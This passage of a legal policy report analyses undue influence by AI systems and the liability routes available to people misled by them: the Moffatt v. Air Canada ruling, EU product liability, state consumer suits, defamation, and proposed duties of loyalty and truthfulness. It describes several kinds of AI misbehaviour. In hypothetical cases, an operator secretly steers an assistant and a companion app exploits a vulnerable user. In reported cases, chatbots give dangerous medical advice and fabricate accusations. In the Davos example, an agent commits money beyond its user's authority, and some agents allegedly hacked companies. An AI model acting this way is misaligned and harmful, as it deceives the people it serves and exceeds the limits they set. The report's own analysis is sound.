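| UN factors | Probably not undue: the airline knows more than he does, but there is no hidden aim | Undue: he did not consent, and the operator concealed the steering; his loss makes it worse | Probably undue: her consent is doubtful, she is vulnerable, and the harm is serious |
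| Equitable doctrine | Not undue: there is no special trust, and buying a ticket needs no explanation | Probably undue: he trusted the operator with his savings, and the choice of fund calls for explanation | Probably does not apply: she made no significant contract or gift |
| Directive's "undue influence" | No pressure, but probably a misleading action | Probably no pressure, but a misleading omission | Only if the app pressed her into a decision such as keeping her subscription |
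| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not banned: the error was incidental, and the loss is small | Probably banned, if the loss counts as significant | Probably banned, if the developer could have foreseen the harm and took no adequate precautions |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not banned: grief alone is not a listed vulnerability | Banned only if the assistant exploited his age or another listed vulnerability | Probably banned, if the app exploited her illness |

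### Where the tests disagree

The airline's error is not undue influence under any of the tests. The tests differ most over the steered assistant, because they define the wrong differently. Under the UN factors, the main problem is that the operator hid its aim, while in equity it is that the operator abused the user's trust. The Directive uses the term "undue influence" only for pressure, and Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the loss is significant.

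A smaller loss would change some of the results. Suppose the assistant had steered him towards a mattress that cost £5 more than an equivalent one. The AI Act would probably no longer apply, and the purchase would be too ordinary to call for explanation in equity. But the operator would have hidden a commercial interest, so the UN factors and the Directive's rule on misleading omissions would still apply.

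The companion case shows that the most useful law depends on the kind of decision. Equity deals with contracts and gifts, and the Directive deals with consumers' transactions, so neither would be much help to a woman who stops taking her medication. If the app had persuaded her to give her savings to its developer, equity might give her the best claim. Article 5 covers both decisions because it applies to behaviour in general.

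The tests also differ in how much harm they require. The AI Act requires significant harm, actual or likely. Equity does not require any disadvantage, and an authority can act under the Directive without proof of loss. The Commission reads Article 5 narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The size of the fines is a good reason to require serious harm before imposing one, but not a good reason to conclude that any influence that causes less harm is legitimate.

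Proof may matter more than any of these differences. Evidence of steering is usually in the system prompt or the training records, which the user cannot see. Equity offers the most useful model, because it shifts the burden of proof once the claimant has shown trust and a transaction that calls for explanation. Under the Directive, authorities can similarly require a trader to substantiate factual claims and treat them as inaccurate if it doesn't. Under equity's approach, the retired man would have to show only that he relied on the assistant and that its choice of fund makes little sense for him. The operator would then have to explain the recommendation, which would be hard to do convincingly without producing the system prompt.

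## Deciding who is legally responsible

A person misled by an AI system's error can win compensation even if the error did not amount to undue influence, as the passenger in the real airline case did. Few laws deal specifically with misleading AI output, so most claimants rely on older laws, which differ in the people and losses they cover.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | What it can provide |
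|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company whose chatbot gave the information | A duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | Compensation for secondary harm, mainly lost money |
| Product liability | The developer, or another company in the supply chain | A defect, damage, and a link between them, but not carelessness | Compensation for secondary harm, mainly injury and damaged property |
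| Consumer protection | Any company that deals with consumers | An unfair or deceptive practice | Orders to stop and penalties, sometimes refunds |
| Negligence | The developer or deployer | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and damage | Compensation for secondary harm, mainly injury and its costs |
| Defamation | Whoever counts as the publisher | A false and damaging statement about the claimant that reached someone else, and in the US some degree of fault | Compensation for damage to reputation, or an order to stop |

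### Negligent misrepresentation and Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

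Moffatt also rang the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

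The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five elements of negligent misrepresentation:

1. *Duty of care.* Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
2. *Misleading statement.* The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. *Carelessness.* Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It pointed to the linked page, but did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
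4. *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and the other wrong.
5. *Resulting loss.* The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt's enquiries beforehand and persistence afterwards supported this.

Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between the full price and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The award contains two arithmetic errors. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound ticket should come to $464.23, not $474.23, so the damages should have been $670.88.

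The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the tribunal did not decide whether those terms would have protected the airline. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was using, so the case may not have involved a language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

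The woman in the medicines case would find two of the elements harder to prove. An airline owes its customers a duty to describe its own fares accurately, but it is less clear what duty the developer of a free, general-purpose chatbot owes to someone who asks about medicines. She would also have to show that the developer had been careless, and the developer could offer evidence of its testing, which Air Canada did not do. Her brother's claim would be weaker still, because he relied on her rather than on anything the developer had told him.

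### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, which left the status of software unclear. An investigator therefore needs the release date of the model version, although an update that substantially changes a product can count as a new product.

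The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for a language model usually means the developer. A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

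The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss of data, except where the claimant used them only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. The woman could therefore claim for stomach bleeding, and the user of the companion app could claim if the app worsened her psychotic illness. The passenger who lost a discount and the retired man whose fund charged high fees could not claim under the Directive.

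Courts have yet to apply the Directive's new rules, so whether a false answer can make software defective is an open question. According to the Directive's introductory text, information is not itself a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A column in the Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are information in the same sense. The injured person could reply that a newspaper only carries the advice, while the chatbot's software generates it, so the fault is in the product itself. The second argument seems stronger, particularly if the same version repeatedly gives the same dangerous answer.

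A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025, in a suit against the companion-app company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the retired man would have to rely on national law, without those presumptions, to recover his financial loss.

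### Consumer protection and the states' suits against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law lets public authorities act on behalf of many users at once. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports that at least eight US states have sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in state courts on 14 October 2026. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of hurting children and lying to Iowans.

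The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that it feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. Some of the allegations concern AI agents that hacked into other companies.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving them, and has outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections do not work as intended.

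The allegation about safety testing may be the easiest to prove, because the states can compare the company's public statements with its internal records without proving what the chatbot told any particular user or whether that person believed it. For the allegation about medical advice, the states need transcripts and some evidence of how often the advice was dangerous.

These laws generally allow an authority to seek penalties and changes to a product without proving that each consumer lost something. They can therefore deter primary harm, but the penalties usually go to the state rather than to the people misled. A user who wants compensation for an illness will normally need to bring her own claim.

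### Negligence and unlicensed practice: the medical-advice suits

Two men have brought such claims over ChatGPT's medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (a blockage in an artery of the lung). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that he says the advice was often couched in spiritual guidance.

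David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions, and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his claim that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting the chatbot. He contends that its advice broke California law.

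Both suits were at an early stage when CBS News reported them in July and October 2026, and no court had tested the allegations.

Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. A court would have to decide where general information ends and medical practice begins. Explaining what a pulmonary embolism is would surely count as information, but telling a particular man that he need not see a doctor about his chest pain looks much more like practice, regardless of the terms of service.

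Even if Winters wins that argument, he will probably have to prove causation. He would need to show that he would have sought treatment sooner without the chatbot's replies, and that earlier treatment would have prevented or reduced the harm. Group data on how often early treatment succeeds can help with the second point, if doctors have it. Nobody seems to have comparable data on how often a reassuring reply delays treatment, so the first point will depend heavily on the transcript.

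Rosenthal has a different difficulty, because he had a doctor's advice and chose to ignore it. If the chatbot reassured him only after he had decided, his lawyers will struggle to show that he acted because of the reassurance, unless he would otherwise have changed his mind.

### Defamation: harm through what others were told

A defamation claimant need not have used the AI system. The damage comes from what people who read the false statement, or hear about it from a reader, may think of the claimant. American, German and English law treat this damage differently.

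In May 2025, OpenAI won one of the first such cases in the United States. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. The Georgia court rejected Walters' claim for three independent reasons:

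- *Meaning.* A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.
- *Fault.* Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely because it knew its model could make mistakes, since that would make it liable for every error, however careful it had been.
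- *Damages.* Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The suit concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google did not argue that the statements were true.

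The ruling is only a limited defeat for Google, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Starbuck bases two of his main allegations on the chatbot's own output. He says this included claims that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. Google objected that Starbuck portrays the chatbot as a habitual liar but wants the court to believe these claims. The judge would not rule out that they were true. They are weak evidence, since a language model can generate false claims about its own design as easily as about a person. Google's records should settle both points.

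Starbuck's warnings to Google may matter more. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so he will have to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means showing that the people at Google who were responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The letters would be good evidence of malice if they identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible read them but did nothing. The court did not have the letters and does not know what they contained.

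Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar false statement but dropped the case.

German courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court granted an injunction to a publishing house and its subsidiary after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, linked them to subscription scams. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the summary attributed information about unrelated companies to them. Under German law, a search engine is normally liable for what it links to only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, but the court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because the AI Overview evaluated the sources, arranged them under its own headings,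 and made claims that none of them contained.

The court also reasoned that a search engine cannot check every page it links to, but that Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it. That reasoning may apply less well to a chatbot that answers from its training alone, since there are no source pages to compare with its answer. Even so, a Hamburg court had applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm have reached similar positions through competition law, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

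The Munich ruling is provisional, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, as Security Management notes. The ruling prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The publishers could get this injunction without proving that Google was at fault or that they had lost money, but it does not compensate them.

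TCI Law objects that if a company is liable without prior warning, its safest course is to have its AI never criticise anyone, but then the AI could not tell a user that a suspicious email is a scam. However, Google managed to stop showing the disputed claims after the publishers complained.

In England, a claimant must also show under the Defamation Act 2013 that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks this would be difficult if only one person saw the output and did not believe it. Answers also vary from user to user, so a claimant may be unable to find out how many people saw the same falsehood. It is also unsettled whether the developer, the deployer or anyone else counts as the publisher of a chatbot's words.

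### How courts have received the defences

OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia because Riehl had seen them and doubted the answer. Google tried the same argument in Delaware, but the judge could not tell what warnings its users had seen and left the issue for later. In Munich, the court found nothing in the summary suggesting it might be unreliable. TCI Law reports that Google's summaries now end with a small grey note that AI responses may include mistakes, but it is unclear whether the note was there at the time.

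These rulings are compatible if a warning matters only insofar as it changes how a reasonable reader understands the answer. Goldman observes that if general disclaimers were always enough, defamation suits over chatbots would be pointless. Tedone expects disclaimers to become less effective as people come to trust AI more. A person whose reputation suffers also never accepted the terms of service. In the EU, a company cannot exclude liability under the Product Liability Directive through its contract terms.

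Companies often argue that the user's reliance was unreasonable because they should have checked the output. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected this argument because both the right and the wrong information came from Air Canada. The Munich court held that links to the sources did not excuse Google, because a summary that reads as a complete answer gives people no reason to open them. The defence should be stronger if the user had a specific reason for doubt. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has ignored an ordinary professional duty, and a patient who follows a chatbot despite having a leaflet that contradicts it has at least been careless.

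A defendant can argue that the user's free decision broke the chain of causation. This argument is weak when the company offers advice for people to act on, because it should expect them to do so. Moffatt chose to buy the tickets, and the tribunal treated that choice as the reliance his claim required. The argument is stronger when the user's action was hard to foresee. If the man with bromide poisoning received an answer about cleaning products, a court might well find that eating bromide for three months was his own decision. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a disagreement about how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. Nobody can predict a particular invented answer, but some scholars argue that foreseeing that general kind of error is enough.

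*Free speech.* According to Security Management, the Munich court held that the constitution protects a person's opinions but not statements produced by an algorithm. In the Character Technologies case, the Florida judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. But free speech can protect a company indirectly. In the case against Google, the Delaware court applied the US constitutional rule that public figures must prove actual malice, without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

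Section 230, a US statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A forum can use this defence when a member posts a lie. A chatbot's developer would have to argue that an invented accusation came from someone else, which is difficult when no source contains it. The defence looks more plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a false statement from a website. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why they think the statute does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not rely on the statute in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, so the Delaware ruling does not settle whether it applies.

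Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. A California statute, AB 316, has since ruled out a version of this argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence, but can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

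Delaware officials proposed in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to businesses that AI systems run, according to Claims Journal. An injured person could then sue such a business directly, but would gain little if it had no money or insurance.

### Developer, deployer and user

Whoever controlled the cause of the misleading output should be responsible for it. A developer chooses the training data and methods, so it is the natural defendant when a model invents facts or has learned to flatter. A deployer writes the system prompt and chooses where to use the model, so it should answer for a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor, or for putting a general-purpose model on a pharmacy's website without testing it on questions about medicines. Both may be responsible if the developer knew that its model often gave wrong doses and the pharmacy ignored the developer's warning.

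Users can also be responsible, particularly professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed, and the judge fined them. A doctor who passes a chatbot's wrong diagnosis on to a patient is still answerable to that patient. The woman who casually tells her brother that two medicines are safe probably owes him no professional duty.

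Courts can divide the cost between several parties. Suppose the woman's injuries are worth £40,000, and a court puts 45% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 25% on her for ignoring the leaflet. Her damages fall to £30,000. Where the law makes defendants jointly liable, she can collect the full £30,000 from either company, which can then claim the other's share. The developer would then pay £18,000 and the deployer £12,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, as in some US states, she loses £12,000 if the deployer is bankrupt. A contract between the two companies may move the cost from one to the other, but it doesn't reduce what she can claim.

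In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) separates people who choose to rely on an AI system from those who have no say in its use, such as a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care. The first group has some control over the risk. The woman could have asked a pharmacist, while a man whose employer receives a false report about him could have done nothing to prevent it. This difference is a good reason to reduce her compensation, but not his, for carelessness. Herbosch also argues that AI needs only limited changes to existing law, because courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment.

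AI agents make control harder to trace. Yao describes a man who asked one to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to contact people, but not to spend that much. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

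Yao proposes that courts classify each stage of an interaction by who controlled it:

| Who controlled what | Closest existing law |
|---|---|
| The user directed each step | Product defects and failure to warn |
| The user set the goal and the agent chose the means | Rules on independent contractors |
| The AI system recommended what to do and the user did it | Negligent misrepresentation and professional malpractice |
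| The agent departed from anything the user had approved | Strict product liability, and the rules for employees who go off on business of their own |

The medicines case falls in the third row, and the Davos case mostly in the second. Classifying a case requires a complete log of the exchange, which the company usually holds. Yao would therefore make record-keeping part of a developer's duty of care, along with checks that the agent is staying within the user's limits. Logs would also help honest defendants, because they can show that the user approved the step that caused the harm.

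### A false belief with no further loss

Suppose the woman believes the chatbot's reply but never takes the second medicine. She has suffered primary harm, but she would almost certainly get no compensation. Negligence and negligent misrepresentation require damage that the law recognises, and a mistaken belief does not normally qualify. She has no expenses to recover, and the correct answer would fix her mistake at no cost. The user whose chatbot endorsed all her suspicions about her doctor has lost much more, but if she stays well, the same rules would probably leave her without a claim unless a doctor can diagnose a psychological injury.

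There are practical reasons for this rule. If people could sue over every false answer, a chatbot with a 1% error rate and 100 million answers a day would create a million possible claims daily. Courts would also have to decide what each belief was worth, and companies might respond by refusing to answer useful questions. But the rule also means that nobody can sue when the same output causes a small or invisible harm to very many people. A steered answer that misleads a million voters about a candidate's record could matter more than Moffatt's fare, but no individual voter could show a loss of even $650.

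Defamation is a partial exception because the law may presume that some accusations, such as those of serious crimes, damage a reputation, but the claim belongs to the person accused, not to the reader who was deceived. Orders to stop, like the one the Munich publishers won, and penalties under consumer law are also exceptions.

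## Preventing and correcting the influence

Lawsuits come after the damage, and people who have suffered only a false belief can seldom bring one. Other duties could apply sooner or without a court, requiring companies to test a model before release, help users check its answers, put users' interests ahead of sponsors', or correct errors that have already reached people. Some companies have voluntarily accepted a few of these duties, but several exist only as proposals.

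### Testing for manipulation before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how well it manipulates people. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back, which stops the influence before any output reaches the public.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing each new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause harm on a severe scale. The company must then add safeguards and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The level is still exploratory, and Google DeepMind (2026) links it to the kind of experiment that Akbulut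 and colleagues ran.

The framework would not cover most of the cases in this report. It treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody exploits a model's abilities to cause harm, so an honest error about two medicines falls outside it. A sponsor who steers one financial assistant probably would not cause severe harm. The framework has a lower tier for significant but not severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but no such tier for manipulation. The company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may take into account that rivals' models are just as capable and less well protected. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this reliance on internal judgement and the limited external accountability.

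The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, adds some outside scrutiny. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories assess the risk of harmful manipulation before they put a model on the EU market and report the results to the AI Office. The Code defines this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That definition would cover an election campaign's chatbot more easily than a companion app that agrees with a psychotic user. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories to the Code, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement.

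A test before release also can't detect a hidden instruction that a deployer adds six months later, but the developer can test whether the model obeys instructions to mislead. GPT-5.2 mostly did not obey when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that developers can build in some resistance. Information from real use can reveal some of what tests miss. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed such information in July.

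Good tests need many participants. A developer would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in donations from 12% to 15%, the difference between the cards and the AI conversations in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues. The result would cover only one kind of decision. The EU's Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered approach that reserves the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models, and it says safety benchmarks are still in development. There seems to be no study yet of whether such testing reduces harm after release.

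### Truthful instructions and help with checking

The easiest measure to apply when a model generates output is an instruction to use only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues found that it cut false claims sharply and made the case for conspiracy theories much less persuasive, although the model could still mislead by selecting facts. The instruction is little use against a deployer who wants to mislead people, because the deployer can leave it out. It may also do little to prevent unintended errors, since a model can follow it and still produce a falsehood from its training data.

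Companies can also show users how uncertain an answer is. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which hedging phrases reduced people's trust in an AI system and made their judgements more accurate. But Wu and colleagues found that hedging also makes correct answers less convincing. A warning therefore helps most when it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong and all of them carry the same notice, users can't tell from the notice which answers to doubt.

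*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that survey respondents disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct encouragement to double-check a result. The paper also suggests that regular users don't need the same reminder with every prompt, though beginners may. This is evidence of which messages people prefer, but those messages may not lead anyone to check.

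Irons and colleagues tested what helps people who do check AI output. An AI tool had extracted details, such as a study's location or main finding, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had 162 people in the United States judge 15 of the tool's answers, about 30% of which had been replaced with plausible wrong ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an AI-written explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI had checked the answer, but the model that wrote the explanations had also written the answers.

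| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

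Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the groups made very different mistakes. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. If 30% of answers are wrong and a group accepts a share *w* of those, its acceptance rate minus its accuracy equals 0.6*w* − 0.3. For the group with AI explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 60%. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was significantly worse than the others at spotting wrong answers.

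Passages also lead people to reject more correct answers. Suppose people behave the same way with an assistant that gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong. With passages, they would accept about 10 of the wrong answers and reject about 150 of the right ones. With AI explanations, they would accept about 30 wrong answers and reject about 20 right ones. Passages are therefore better for a question about medicines, where a false "safe" can do much more damage than a needless call to a pharmacist. An explanation may be good enough for trivia.

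The result applies only to explanations from a model told to justify the answer, though the model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Explanations that argue both for and against the answer might mislead fewer people. An exploratory analysis found no difference in accuracy for simple facts, but for lists and summaries participants were more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation. The participants also had little at stake. People might check more carefully when mistakes cost them money, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they also got feedback.

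A chatbot can't show source passages when it answers from its training alone. When it can show them, the passages may not reveal an omission if the missing fact is elsewhere in the document. A visible source can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it may have done for the dermatologists who abandoned correct answers.

### Disclosure and loyalty where interests conflict

A user can check every fact in a recommendation and still not discover that a sponsor paid for it. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect what it recommends.

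Disclosure would at least make consent possible. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission already has guidelines on disclosing connections that might affect the credibility of an endorsement, but how it will apply them to AI agents is unclear. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because it works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Someone who delegates a purchase may also never see the options that the agent passed over. The conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* support their doubts, since revealing the AI's aim did little to weaken its influence.

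They therefore propose a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would fall on the developers and deployers of AI agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets. These companies would have to:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee;
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
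- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The ban on steering applies to the agent's output, and the approval rule to the step from output to action. The case for both rests on an analogy with human professionals, since nobody seems to have tested how such a duty would change what agents recommend. The drawbacks are easier to predict. Companies would lose some commissions and might charge users more, and each approval would slow the agent down. Genasci Smith and colleagues would not require approval for every action, since that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

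US common law probably does not impose this duty on AI companies, so Congress or regulators would have to create it. The proposal begins with healthcare and finance, and it applies only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated. It would clearly cover an agent that moved the retired man's £40,000 into the sponsor's fund on its own. If the assistant only advised him and he moved the money himself, the company could argue that the duty did not apply. This gap is serious because an assistant can steer a user through advice at least as easily as through action. The duty also does not address honest errors, which even a loyal adviser can make.

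Private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce it. If an AI travel agent books a partner hotel that costs £20 more than an equally good one, few customers will notice and hardly anyone will sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. A company that steers users on purpose is unlikely to report itself, so the FTC would also need to run its own tests or inspect records.

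In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft when the Stanford brief came out in August.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

A broader proposal, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, would cover unintentional errors as well as steering. It addresses what they call careless speech, which is plausible and confident output that contains subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. They expect its harm to build up slowly across science, education and public debate. No single reader loses enough to sue, so liability law does little to address it.

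*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) finds only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly for particular sectors, professions or state institutions. It proposes a duty that would require developers to minimise careless speech, bring their models closer to the truth, and draw on more varied and representative sources. The University of Oxford (2024) mentions fact-checking and confidence scores as possible features. The duty applies to the output, so it could prevent primary harm even when no secondary harm follows. US law is further from such a duty. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites the legal scholar Jane Bambauer's view that there is no general duty to strangers to publish accurate information.

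The objection that no developer could comply would be decisive against a duty never to say anything false, but it is much weaker against a duty to take reasonable care. Wachter and colleagues themselves write that most technical fixes are partial, and that eliminating falsehoods before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge. Reasonable care might instead mean measuring error rates on questions with documented answers, publishing the results and fixing the errors found. Wachter and colleagues propose to minimise careless speech, which is closer to a duty of reasonable care.

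The harder objection is that someone has to decide what is true. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see large benefits in truthfulness standards for AI, but warn that political interests could capture the bodies that apply them and use them for censorship and propaganda. Even honest judges could do damage, because many statements are vague, subjective or disputed, and training a model on biased judgements of truth could teach it to be sycophantic or deceptive (*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, 2024). The paper describes a possible remedy, in which a skilled evaluator cross-examines the model, for example by asking whether a day of independent research would change the evaluator's mind about a claim.

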